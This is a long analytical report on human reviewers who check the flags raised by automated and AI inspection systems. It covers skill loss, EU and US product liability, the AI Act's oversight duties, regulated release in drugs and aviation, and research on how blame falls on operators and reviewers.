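The most commonly proposed remedy is regular work with the machine off, which Bainbridge recommended for process operators in 1983. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule it, either in routine work or on a simulator, and to separately audit performance with and without AI. They report no trial of either measure.

The colonoscopy studies come close to testing whether regular unaided work preserves skill, though they weren't designed to. After the software arrived in Poland, 47% of the examinations in the study were done without it, far more unaided practice than any factory is likely to schedule, and detection in those examinations still fell. In Japan, doctors also worked both with and without the software, and detection held steady. If the Polish fall is real, regularly switching the software off isn't enough by itself to preserve skill. To find out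 whether it helps, a researcher would have to compare inspectors who get unaided shifts with inspectors who don't.

On a line with few defects, an unaided shift would also give little practice. At a defect rate of 1%, a tray of 100 boards contains one defective board on average, and more than a third of trays contain none. The plant would have to add defective boards to the tray and give inspectors feedback, as airports do with fictional threats.

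Another option is to have the inspector record her own verdict before the screen shows the machine's. Inspectors would keep searching for themselves, and the machine would still check every board. The plant could also measure unaided skill continuously, without waiting for an outage. This takes more time, because someone has to settle the disagreements. It also works less well at a station that receives only flagged boards, because inspectors there already know the machine flagged each one. The plant could hide the machine's mark and mix in some unflagged boards.

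Budzyń and colleagues mention a possible safeguard called *cognitive forcing*, a family of techniques that make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In their reply to the letters, they write that behavioural research suggests it might help, and they cite an experiment by Kunar and Watson (2023) on how to tell people that detection software is fallible. This evidence does not show that such techniques preserve skill over months.

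Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI which explains its output might limit deskilling. The Siemens trial showed that a heatmap improves decisions while it is on the screen, but it had no later session in which workers inspected boards without the software. Such a session would have shown whether they had learned from the heatmaps or come to depend on them.

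## What laws and quality standards say about who answers for a unit

Even a skilled reviewer will sometimes clear a defective board. Suppose the machine flags a board with a cracked solder joint, the reviewer clears it, and another company builds the board into an electric heater. Two years later the heater catches fire and burns its owner. The owner can claim compensation, a regulator can demand a recall, and the board maker can discipline the reviewer. These are separate proceedings with their own rules, and the reviewer is central only to the disciplinary one.

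### Why the maker pays

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the owner to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. He does not need to prove that anyone was careless, or know that anyone inspected the board. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so showing that a trained reviewer looked at the joint does not help the board maker.

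Lawyers call this *strict liability*. The usual justification is that the maker controls production and can insure against injuries or cover their cost through its prices, while a customer cannot check a solder joint. The heater company and the board maker are both liable, and the owner can claim the full amount from either. Hiring an outside firm to review the flags would not lower the board maker's liability, because the directive allows no reduction when a third party's mistake contributed to the damage.

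The flag weakens the maker's two most relevant defences. A company is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but an inspection image that shows the crack defeats that argument. In most member states, a company is also not liable if science and technology could not have discovered the defect at the time, but here the machine detected it. Even an unflagged crack would rarely qualify, because this defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, regardless of how one factory set its inspection machine.

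The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property. It does not cover the heater itself or property used only for business, and only natural persons can claim. If the fire had destroyed a company's warehouse and hurt nobody, the company would have to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow, a unit has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design "even though all possible care was exercised". This test compares the unit with the maker's own design rather than with what customers may expect, though a cracked joint fails both tests. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, have not adopted strict liability in tort and use warranty and negligence law instead.

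The reviewer's conduct can still matter in an American court. Many states allow punitive damages against a company that knowingly disregarded a danger, and records showing that managers knew reviewers were clearing flags without reading them could support such a claim.

### What changes in December 2026

Europe has had strict product liability since a 1985 directive. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Two heaters from one production run can therefore fall under different laws if the company first supplies one by that date and the other after it. The old and new regimes are likely to run side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

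Software now counts as a product, so if a fault in the heater's control program caused the fire, the owner could claim against the program's developer as well as the heater company. A manufacturer also could not argue that the defect arose after sale if it came from software or an update under that manufacturer's control.

The rules on evidence matter more for inspected units. Once the owner presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company may still try to prove otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the owner shows that one is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it.

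Inspection images, review logs and emails about staffing could all be relevant. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. The stored image could prove much more than a log entry showing only that the machine flagged the board and the reviewer cleared it. Such an entry would prove little because, on the example line, only about 2% of the boards she clears after a flag are defective.

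According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany has extended disclosure beyond the parties to a case, so a court can also order suppliers and software providers to produce evidence. The inspection system's supplier could therefore have to hand over test results, though it may withhold trade secrets. If it refuses, the court does not presume that the board was defective.

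Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and at least four had done so by late November. Reed Smith's summer survey listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as complete, and Germany published its act on 27 October. Of the other 23 states, 11 had draft laws at the time of the survey, seven were at an early stage, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, forecast that many states would miss the deadline.

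If a member state is late in transposing the directive, an injured person there generally cannot enforce it against a private company. The claimant has to rely on the older national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The maker would still be strictly liable, but the claimant might have weaker rights to see the maker's records.

Great Britain also keeps its existing strict liability law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal, open for consultation until 14 January 2027, to treat software and AI systems as products. Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements.

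Making claims easier to win could change the best decision at the review station, because compensation is part of the cost of an escape. Suppose one escaped board in 1,000 leads to a successful claim for €100,000, and a scrapped board costs €5. Each escape then costs €100 in expected compensation, the same as 20 scrapped boards. If the new evidence rules doubled the share of injured people who win, expected compensation would rise to €200, or 40 scrapped boards. On the example line, review stops saving money when an escape costs as much as about 50 scrapped boards, even with a rested reviewer. These estimates of the cost of an escape leave out recalls and lost customers.

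### Recovering the money from the inspection supplier

After paying the owner, the board maker may want to recover some of the money from the company that supplied the inspection system. The European Union directive offers little help with this. It preserves a right of recourse between companies liable for the same damage, including makers of defective components. But a component must be part of the product or connected to it, and the inspection system stays in the factory.

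The burned owner might sue the inspection system's supplier directly, arguing that the system is itself a defective product. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The argument has almost no force here because the system flagged the board, though it could have some if the system had missed a crack in a safety-critical part.

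That leaves the maker with the purchase contract and national law on negligence and contribution. The maker can usually recover a loss from the supplier if the system caused it by performing worse than the supplier promised. A promise to "detect solder defects" could easily lead to a dispute. A better contract specifies a hit rate and a false-call rate for named types of defect at a stated threshold, and a test to check them.

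Under such a contract, a single escape doesn't prove a breach, because a system that catches the promised 95% of defects will still miss about five in 100. The plant would need to test the system on known defects. If it missed ten or more out of 100, the plant would have a good case, because a system that met the promise would miss that many less than 3% of the time.

The maker will find it harder to recover its losses from the supplier if a reviewer cleared the flag, because the supplier can reply that its machine found the crack and the maker's own employee overruled it. The maker might answer that the machine marked the wrong place, or that it made far more false calls than promised and so made the reviewer less responsive to flags. The baggage trials make the second argument plausible in general, but it would be hard to prove for one board. The second argument fails if the plant's own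 engineer had lowered the threshold.

The maker cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured owner, but the supplier can often limit what it owes the maker. If the supplier caps its liability at the price of the system, one serious injury could cost the maker several times what it can recover from the supplier. Reed Smith advises companies to review indemnities, rights of recourse and access to information in their supplier agreements before the new rules apply.

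### When inspection counts as high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates systems before anyone is hurt. Most of its oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems, and many inspection systems are not in that group. A machine that compares measurements with limits set by an engineer probably does not count as AI under the Act, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only execute rules written by people.

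A trained model is AI, but under the Act's product rules it is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is such a product itself, and that product requires assessment by an outside body. A model that inspects circuit boards is not a component of the boards.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that a component is a safety component only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A recital excludes systems that serve only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations".

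This wording leaves doubt about a model that looks for cracks in brake discs, since that is quality control with a safety purpose. The model is part of the inspection machine, not the brakes, so it probably isn't a safety component of either, but this reading is untested. The Commission's guidelines on classification may help, though they were still in draft in November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Under the draft, a company cannot keep a system out of the high-risk group just by adding a human reviewer.

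| System in the factory | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Board inspection with limits set by an engineer | Not an AI system |
| Trained model that looks for scratches on cooker hoods | AI, but not high-risk |
| Trained model that looks for cracks in brake discs | Probably not high-risk, but unsettled |
| Trained model that stops a robot arm when someone comes near | High-risk if the machinery needs outside assessment |
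| Trained model that rates the reviewers' performance | High-risk under the employment rules |

The last row covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, which the Act lists as high-risk. A plant could therefore bring itself under the Act without realizing it by having a model score reviewers on their speed and hit rate. A supervisor who calculates hit rates on seeded defects in a spreadsheet is not using AI.

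Machinery was the subject of a long dispute. The European Parliament wanted to exempt regulated products in general, arguing that existing safety laws already covered them (Caroli, 2026, *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*). Under the final text, the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

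The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a timetable by the refrigeration trade association AREA (2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI are not yet available, but that the regulation's essential safety requirements still apply.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Article 14 does not mention the opposite problem, dismissing correct flags, which was common in the baggage trials.

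Article 26 requires the *deployer*, here the factory, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The factory must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months and tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace. Even a well-trained reviewer arguably lacks support if she has three seconds per flag, or authority if she needs a supervisor's permission to reject a unit. Neither article sets a hit rate for overseers or explains how a company should show that they catch mistakes.

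The requirements that the Commission must carry over for machinery include Article 14 but not Article 26. The machine's maker will therefore have to design for human oversight, but the AI rules will not require the factory to staff that oversight properly. General workplace safety law will still apply.

The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as evaluating workers and from 2 August 2028 for safety components. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, but not systems that public authorities use. Before the law passed, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quoted the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky calling the exemption "a loophole". Plants that often retrain their models will need to know how much retraining counts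 as a significant change.

A lighter duty already applies to ordinary inspection models. European Union law requires companies that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although since July 2026 the text has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. Showing new reviewers some of the machine's mistakes could be one such measure.

### Who signs for drugs, aircraft and tested parts

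Most manufacturers can decide for themselves who releases a unit. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001, a widely used quality management standard, requires only that release records identify the person who authorised the release. The standard is voluntary, though many customers insist on it. Drug and aircraft regulators, however, specify who may sign for a release.

21 CFR 211.22 requires American drug makers to have a *quality control unit* with the authority to approve or reject materials and finished drugs. The unit must also make sure someone fully investigates any production errors. If a camera flags a vial for a glass particle and a reviewer clears it, the quality control unit is responsible for the approved procedure the reviewer followed and for the batch's release, even if nobody in the unit saw the vial.

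Senior managers may also have to answer for a defective unit. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodent contamination in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. The statute he was convicted under also covers drugs, so an executive who could have fixed an overloaded inspection station might be prosecuted even without personally clearing any vials.

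EU law requires a named professional, the *Qualified Person*, to certify each batch of medicine before release. Directive 2001/83/EC sets the education and experience this person needs. The Qualified Person can rely on inspections by colleagues, such as the reviewer who cleared a vial, but remains responsible for certifying the batch. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person they suspect of failing in these duties.

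The EU's manufacturing rules for sterile medicines, known as Annex 1, also set conditions for inspection itself. People who inspect containers by eye must requalify at least once a year, in tests that account for line speed and fatigue, and they must take frequent breaks. An automated system must perform at least as well as manual inspection, and the plant must test it with representative defects before start-up and at regular intervals during each batch. These checks resemble the fictional threats seeded at airports, but they test the machine rather than the person who reviews its flags.

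In July 2025, the Commission published a draft Annex 22, which would add rules for AI, and took comments until 7 October 2025. As a consultation draft, it creates no duties. For critical uses, it would permit only models that stop learning once in service and always give the same output for the same input. A model would also have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If a company tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task.

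In European aircraft maintenance, authorised *certifying staff* sign the release to service on behalf of their organisation. Inspectors who look for flaws with methods such as ultrasound need separate qualifications, typically under the standard EN 4179 or its American counterpart NAS 410. Under both standards, employers certify their own inspectors. In many other industries, an independent body certifies inspectors under ISO 9712, and the employer then authorises them to work.

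ISO 9712 sets three levels of inspector certification, and a Level 1 inspector is not responsible for interpreting results. A plant that follows the standard could not give flagged X-ray images of castings to an uncertified operator to interpret, however good the software was. But certification mainly covers the test method, so an inspector can pass without showing how she responds when software marks the wrong spot.

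### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also concluded that the policies therefore give false reassurance, which makes faulty algorithms easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

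His concern about false reassurance fits flagged-only review well. A manager can truthfully tell a customer that a person checks every flag, and the customer may conclude that fewer defects escape as a result. On the example line, more escape, because rejecting every flagged board would stop 95 of the 100 defective ones, while the machine and a good reviewer together stop about 86. Describing the reviewer as a safety check hides the fact that she is there to save good boards.

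One reply is that Green wrote about governments, which use algorithms to help decide matters such as bail and welfare. People disagree about the right answer in those cases and may never learn it. A factory can cut open a solder joint to see whether it is defective, so each plant can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes and whether Green's first objection applies there. The trials with inspectors suggest that the results will vary with the task and the display.

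Crootof, Kaminski and Price accept in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without much thought. But they note that people can do more than correct errors, such as keeping a process going when the machine fails, and they want the law to specify the person's role and support it. A plant could apply this by stating in writing that the reviewer's job is to pass good units the machine wrongly flagged, and by finding another way to catch the defects it misses.

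Strict liability also limits how far a maker can shift responsibility, because the board maker must compensate the heater's owner whatever the reviewer did. Green's concern still applies inside the company, where managers can blame the reviewer, and in disputes with the supplier, who can cite her verdict.

The sterile-drug rules come closest to what Green asks for, because the plant must demonstrate performance before relying on the machine and keep demonstrating it afterwards. Article 14 of the AI Act is more open to his criticism, because a provider could meet much of the article with a clear display, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, without knowing whether overseers notice errors.

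### Records of a verdict

To reconstruct the decision on the cracked joint, an investigator would need the image exactly as the reviewer saw it, including any mark. The record should also give the machine's score, the threshold, the software version, the reviewer's identity, her verdict, and the times when the board appeared on her screen and when she decided.

The record should also include how many flags the inspector had already reviewed that shift, the recent share of false calls and her hit rate on known defects. Without these, it may show only that she took three seconds to clear a board with a visible crack. They would help show whether she was careless or the station made such a mistake likely.

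The rules differ widely on how long companies must keep such records.

| Rule | Period |
|---|---|
| AI Act, logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months |
| US drug rules, batch production records | At least 1 year after the batch expires |
| EU drug rules, batch documents | 1 year after expiry or 5 years after certification, whichever is longer |
| EU product liability | No retention rule, but claims are possible for 10 years after the product goes on the market, and for 25 if an injury is slow to appear |

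A factory that deleted its logs after six months would have none left when the heater caught fire two years later. Lack of storage space is a weak reason to delete them. If the example line makes 10,000 boards a day for 250 days a year, and the images of each flagged board take up 5 megabytes, ten years of flagged images fit into about 7.4 terabytes. To investigate defects that the machine missed, the plant would also need images of the boards that passed, and storing both sets would take about 17 times as much space.

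Under strict liability, a maker can lose a claim even if it has no records, and it would then lack the evidence to pursue its supplier. Some managers may still prefer to keep fewer records, since they can help a claimant.

### The reviewer's own position

The heater's owner is unlikely to sue the reviewer. The EU directive imposes liability on businesses in the supply chain, and an employee who inspects boards is not one of them. In many countries he could sue her personally for negligence, but employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work and have more money.

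Whether her employer can recover the loss from her depends on national law. German courts normally excuse an employee for slight negligence, divide the loss between employee and employer for ordinary negligence, and can make the employee bear all of it for gross negligence. Overlooking one crack among hundreds of false calls would probably count as slight or ordinary negligence, but pressing "good" all afternoon without looking could count as gross negligence. French law generally holds an employee liable to the employer only if she intended to harm it. In Poland, an employee who causes damage unintentionally owes at most three months' pay.

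These limits apply to financial liability, so the employer may still be able to warn or dismiss the inspector, and the review log will often be its main evidence. German works councils have a say in introducing technology that can monitor employees' performance, so they can negotiate in advance over who may see individual hit rates and for what purpose.

A reviewer who thinks the station is unsafe is better protected if she reports it before an accident. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 forbids retaliation against workers who report suspected breaches of product safety law, and American law has a similar rule for consumer products. Neither clearly covers a complaint that the work is too fast, unless she has reason to believe it involves a breach. Even so, a dated message telling her manager she cannot properly check 600 flags a shift would make it harder for the company to argue later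 that the missed crack was her fault alone.

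## Incident reports and experiments on blame

Employment law may spare a reviewer from paying for a missed crack, but managers, journalists and the public can still blame her for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame the nearest human operator of an automated system for failures she could do little to prevent. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone* because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

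### Operators, pilots and a safety driver

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for one critical water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a recurring clog in the pipes.

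Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it. The alarms added to the pilots' confusion, which was the focus of American news coverage. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning came back.

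In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down. Investigators reported that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

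Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but argues that they got more blame than their control over the system justified. A few well-known accidents can illustrate this but cannot show how common it is. She also writes about public opinion, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on its software and its manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. The technician had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned. The machine had also failed to work as designed, unlike the automation at Three Mile Island and on the Air France flight.

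These differences suggest which escapes a reviewer is likely to be blamed for. She had no warning if the machine never flagged the cracked board, like the Therac-25 technician. But if it flagged the crack and she cleared it, the machine worked correctly and the log shows her verdict, so her employer could easily treat the escape as her mistake, even if she had sorted through hundreds of false calls that day.

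### Missed cracks in welds and a fan blade

Formal investigations of failed inspections sometimes find causes beyond the inspector. *How NDT Companies Can Benefit From Human Factors Knowledge* (McGrath, Holstein and Bertovic, 2016) describes two cases at American nuclear plants. In 2012, the North Anna plant had a weld examined by hand with ultrasound. When workers then machined the weld for a modification, they exposed two leaking cracks, one of them more than an inch long. A second ultrasonic inspection found three more cracks the first had missed, each 50% to 70% of the way through the metal. The root-cause analysis pointed to inadequate training and oversight.

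At the Shearon Harris plant, two analysts missed a sign of a defect in ultrasonic data. The root-cause analysis listed cramped quarters, noise and other distractions as possible contributing factors. One analyst had worked 24 straight days and the other 17. Both considered the conditions typical and were not concerned about them.

In both cases, the official explanation went beyond the individual inspector, which is unexpected given Elish's argument. But neither case was a public disaster, where she thinks a moral crumple zone is most likely. A finding of inadequate training can also lead a plant to retrain one inspector and change nothing else.

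The evidence on working conditions is mixed. McGrath and colleagues cite tests from the early 1990s in which inspectors' detection rates varied substantially from day to day, and even between morning and afternoon. The researchers thought fatigue contributed. But two later studies could not confirm that noise or time pressure made inspectors worse. In one, inspectors seemed to cope by concentrating on the most important information. Working 24 days without a break is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the missed defect at Shearon Harris.

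Unlike the weld cases, an engine failure in February 2018 involved something close to a reviewer dismissing a machine's warning. A fan blade broke on a United Airlines Boeing 777 approaching Honolulu, and the crew landed safely. The engine's maker, Pratt & Whitney, had inspected the blade in 2015, using sound to vibrate the metal and an infrared camera to look for the heat that a crack gives off. The image showed an indication where the crack was, but the inspector attributed it to the paint and returned the blade to service.

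The US National Transportation Safety Board traced this mistake to a lack of training. Pratt & Whitney had continued to class the method as a new technology, which allowed the company to use it without a formal training and certification programme for inspectors. A reviewer who dismisses a bright patch on a heatmap as dirt makes a similar judgement, and her plant may have given her no more training in telling dirt from a defect.

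### A scuff on a rental car

In those cases, the inspection missed a defect. Customers of the rental company Hertz have complained about false calls, which can leave them with a bill.

Hertz began installing damage scanners at American airports in autumn 2024. The system, made by the Israeli company UVeye, photographs each car before and after a rental, and software compares the images. *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) describes a customer who returned a Volkswagen in Atlanta with a one-inch scuff on a wheel. Within minutes, he received a $440 bill, made up of $250 for the repair, a $125 fee for detecting and estimating the damage, and a $65 administrative fee.

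Hertz offered him $52 off if he paid within two days, or $32.50 off within a week. Its chatbot could mark his claim for later review but could not connect him to a person. An emailed question could take ten days to answer, by which time the discount would have expired.

This customer did not deny the scuff, but others disputed the damage itself. Senator Blumenthal's office (2025) wrote to Hertz about a renter who had to pay $195, including $80 for the repair, for a dent that neither the renter nor a Hertz employee had seen. Hertz relied on the scanner's result even though a person had inspected the car. In a separate letter, the chair of a House Oversight subcommittee wrote that Hertz was apparently the only American rental company to bill customers for damage without human review (House Oversight Committee, 2025). Some rivals reportedly had staff check each flag before billing.

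Hertz replied to Ismail that the vast majority of rentals were incident-free and that the scans made the process more transparent. By May 2026, it had scanned more than 675,000 rentals and said only a small percentage had led to charges, according to Infobae's *La IA ya revisa autos de alquiler* (2026).

That figure does not show how many of the charges were correct. Suppose 3% of cars come back with new damage, and the scanner catches 95% of it and wrongly flags 1% of the other cars. If Hertz billed for every flag, it would charge 382 of every 10,000 customers, or less than 4%. Of those 382, about one in four (97) would be paying for damage that did not exist. Blumenthal asked for the numbers needed to work out how many charges were correct, including the scanners' accuracy and how many claims concerned damage an employee had not found.

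The scanner cases do not fit the moral crumple zone in its usual form, because there was no reviewer to blame. One renter, quoted in Information Age's *Hertz faces backlash over AI car scanners*, said employees and managers blamed the "AI scanner" and claimed to have no control over the charge. The customer bore the cost instead. Elish does allow for outsiders in this position, such as the drivers blamed for rear-ending Google's slow, cautious test cars.

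By mid-2026, some customers had got their money back, but the dispute continued. Hertz waived $350 in charges after one customer went public, according to Mexico Business News' *Hertz Uses AI for Car Checks Amid Scrutiny and Disputes*. In July, *AI Can Supply The Damage Data, But Operators Must Apply The Judgments* (Romjue, 2026) reported on the rental industry's first open discussion of the subject. The headline's advice is sensible, but a reviewer on the company's payroll would not remove the conflict of interest. Under the rejection rule, the company needs less evidence to charge a customer when a wrong charge costs it less. If the customer pays without complaint, a wrong charge costs the company nothing and may even earn it money.

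Most factories pay for their own false rejects, so they have a reason to reduce them. The exception is a manufacturer that charges its supplier for the parts it rejects. The supplier then needs access to the images and a prompt second inspection by a person who can cancel the charge, which Hertz's customers also wanted.

### Does accountability make people check?

Experiments give some support to the idea that reviewers check more carefully when they expect to answer for their verdicts. In *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots flew simulated flights that tested them for automation bias. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

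The second result came from a post hoc analysis. Feeling accountable may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran a similar experiment with students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Imposed accountability did help in this experiment, where students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins cites this among the evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that surprisingly little research has examined accountability where people work with automation.

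The two results may differ because professional pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, while students in a laboratory have little at stake until someone gives them a reason to care. If so, threatening experienced inspectors would achieve little. Threats could also slow the line, since inspectors in Bertović's earlier work spent hours on a small area when they feared their superiors' judgement.

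What people have to answer for also matters. The students had to answer for accuracy, which includes both kinds of mistake, so they could improve only by looking more carefully. A reviewer who has to answer only for escapes can more easily just reject more boards.

### What mock jurors punish

Researchers have used fictional malpractice cases to study how people judge someone who overrules a machine. In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had also found nothing than if it had flagged the scan. They were also more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

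The follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had dismissed the flag. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist looked at it twice, first without the AI and then after seeing the flag. For comparison, the table includes a result from the 2025 study, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

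| How the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Without AI (2025 study) | 56.3% |
| Once, after the AI's flag | 74.7% |
| Before the flag and again after it | 52.9% |

The extra reading cut the share of jurors who sided with the patient by about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of 11 points. It did not help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times. AuntMinnie writes that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but the radiologist in the story had rejected that finding. Jurors may have thought that a radiologist who had formed an independent opinion had a better reason to disagree with the AI, but they were not asked for their reasons.

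AJMC (2026) notes that the result may not predict real verdicts and that a second reading might not help if the AI had missed the bleed. The participants also judged a written story alone, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates.

If managers judge as these jurors did, an inspector who records her own verdict before seeing the machine's would be blamed less for a mistake. A plant might want this arrangement anyway to preserve her skill. The effect of known error rates is another reason to record the recent share of false calls with each verdict.

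A second group of studies looks at treatment rather than diagnosis. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The table shows how much higher they rated accepting the AI's advice than rejecting it.

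| Participants | AI recommended standard care | AI recommended non-standard care |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 0.71 points | 0.13 points |
| 248 German physicians | 0.72 points | 0.28 points |
| 1,358 German adults | 0.51 points | −0.14 points |

The differences in the last column could be due to chance. If participants had cared only about standard care, they should have preferred a doctor who rejected non-standard advice, but they did not. The AI's recommendation seems to have offset the doctor's departure from normal practice. The doctors judged least favorably had gone against both the AI and standard care.

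These effects are modest, and the researchers excluded over 40% of participants, mostly under preregistered rules for unfinished surveys and failed attention checks. But the German physicians answered much like the laypeople, so experts may judge a reviewer this way too. If a plant's written procedure requires reviewers to reject flagged boards unless they are sure, a reviewer who clears a defective board has gone against both the procedure and the machine's flag.

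It is less clear how people divide blame when a person and a machine share a decision. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* compared three versions of a legal decision that had gone wrong. But the AI's role, the person's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together, so the study cannot show which of them affects blame. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

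### Defensive rejection

Grayson Baird, who worked on the mock-juror study, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then go through unnecessary tests and worry. The equivalent at an inspection station is *defensive rejection*, in which a reviewer rejects a unit she believes is good because clearing it could get her into trouble.

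We can use the rejection rule to estimate how much this would cost. A reviewer who wants to protect herself replaces the factory's costs with the penalties she expects. Suppose an escape on the example line costs the factory as much as 50 scrapped boards, and her evidence follows the same bell curves as in the decision model. The table shows her best decisions depending on how bad she considers an escape.

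| She acts as if one escape were as bad as | Good boards saved, of 495 | Defective boards released, of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 scrapped boards | 407 | 2.2 |
| 50 scrapped boards (the factory's real cost) | 374 | 1.2 |
| 500 scrapped boards | 228 | 0.1 |
| Only escapes matter | 0 | 0 |

If an inspector fears an escape ten times as much as the factory's costs justify, she scraps about 145 more good boards to prevent roughly one escape, which would cost the factory only as much as scrapping 50. If her manager punishes escapes and ignores false rejects, her safest choice is to reject every flagged board, which the plant could do without an inspector.

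The first row shows that blame can also lead her to clear too many boards. A penalty affects her only if someone traces the mistake to her. A second inspector with a microscope can discover a false reject the same day, while a cracked joint may take years to fail. If she expects a penalty 500 times as large for an escape, but only one escape in 20 is traced to her, she will act as if an escape cost 25 boards and clear too many. Better records of each verdict would make more escapes traceable, which could increase defensive rejection unless the plant also reduces the penalty. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some hospitals already store the AI's findings permanently with the images.

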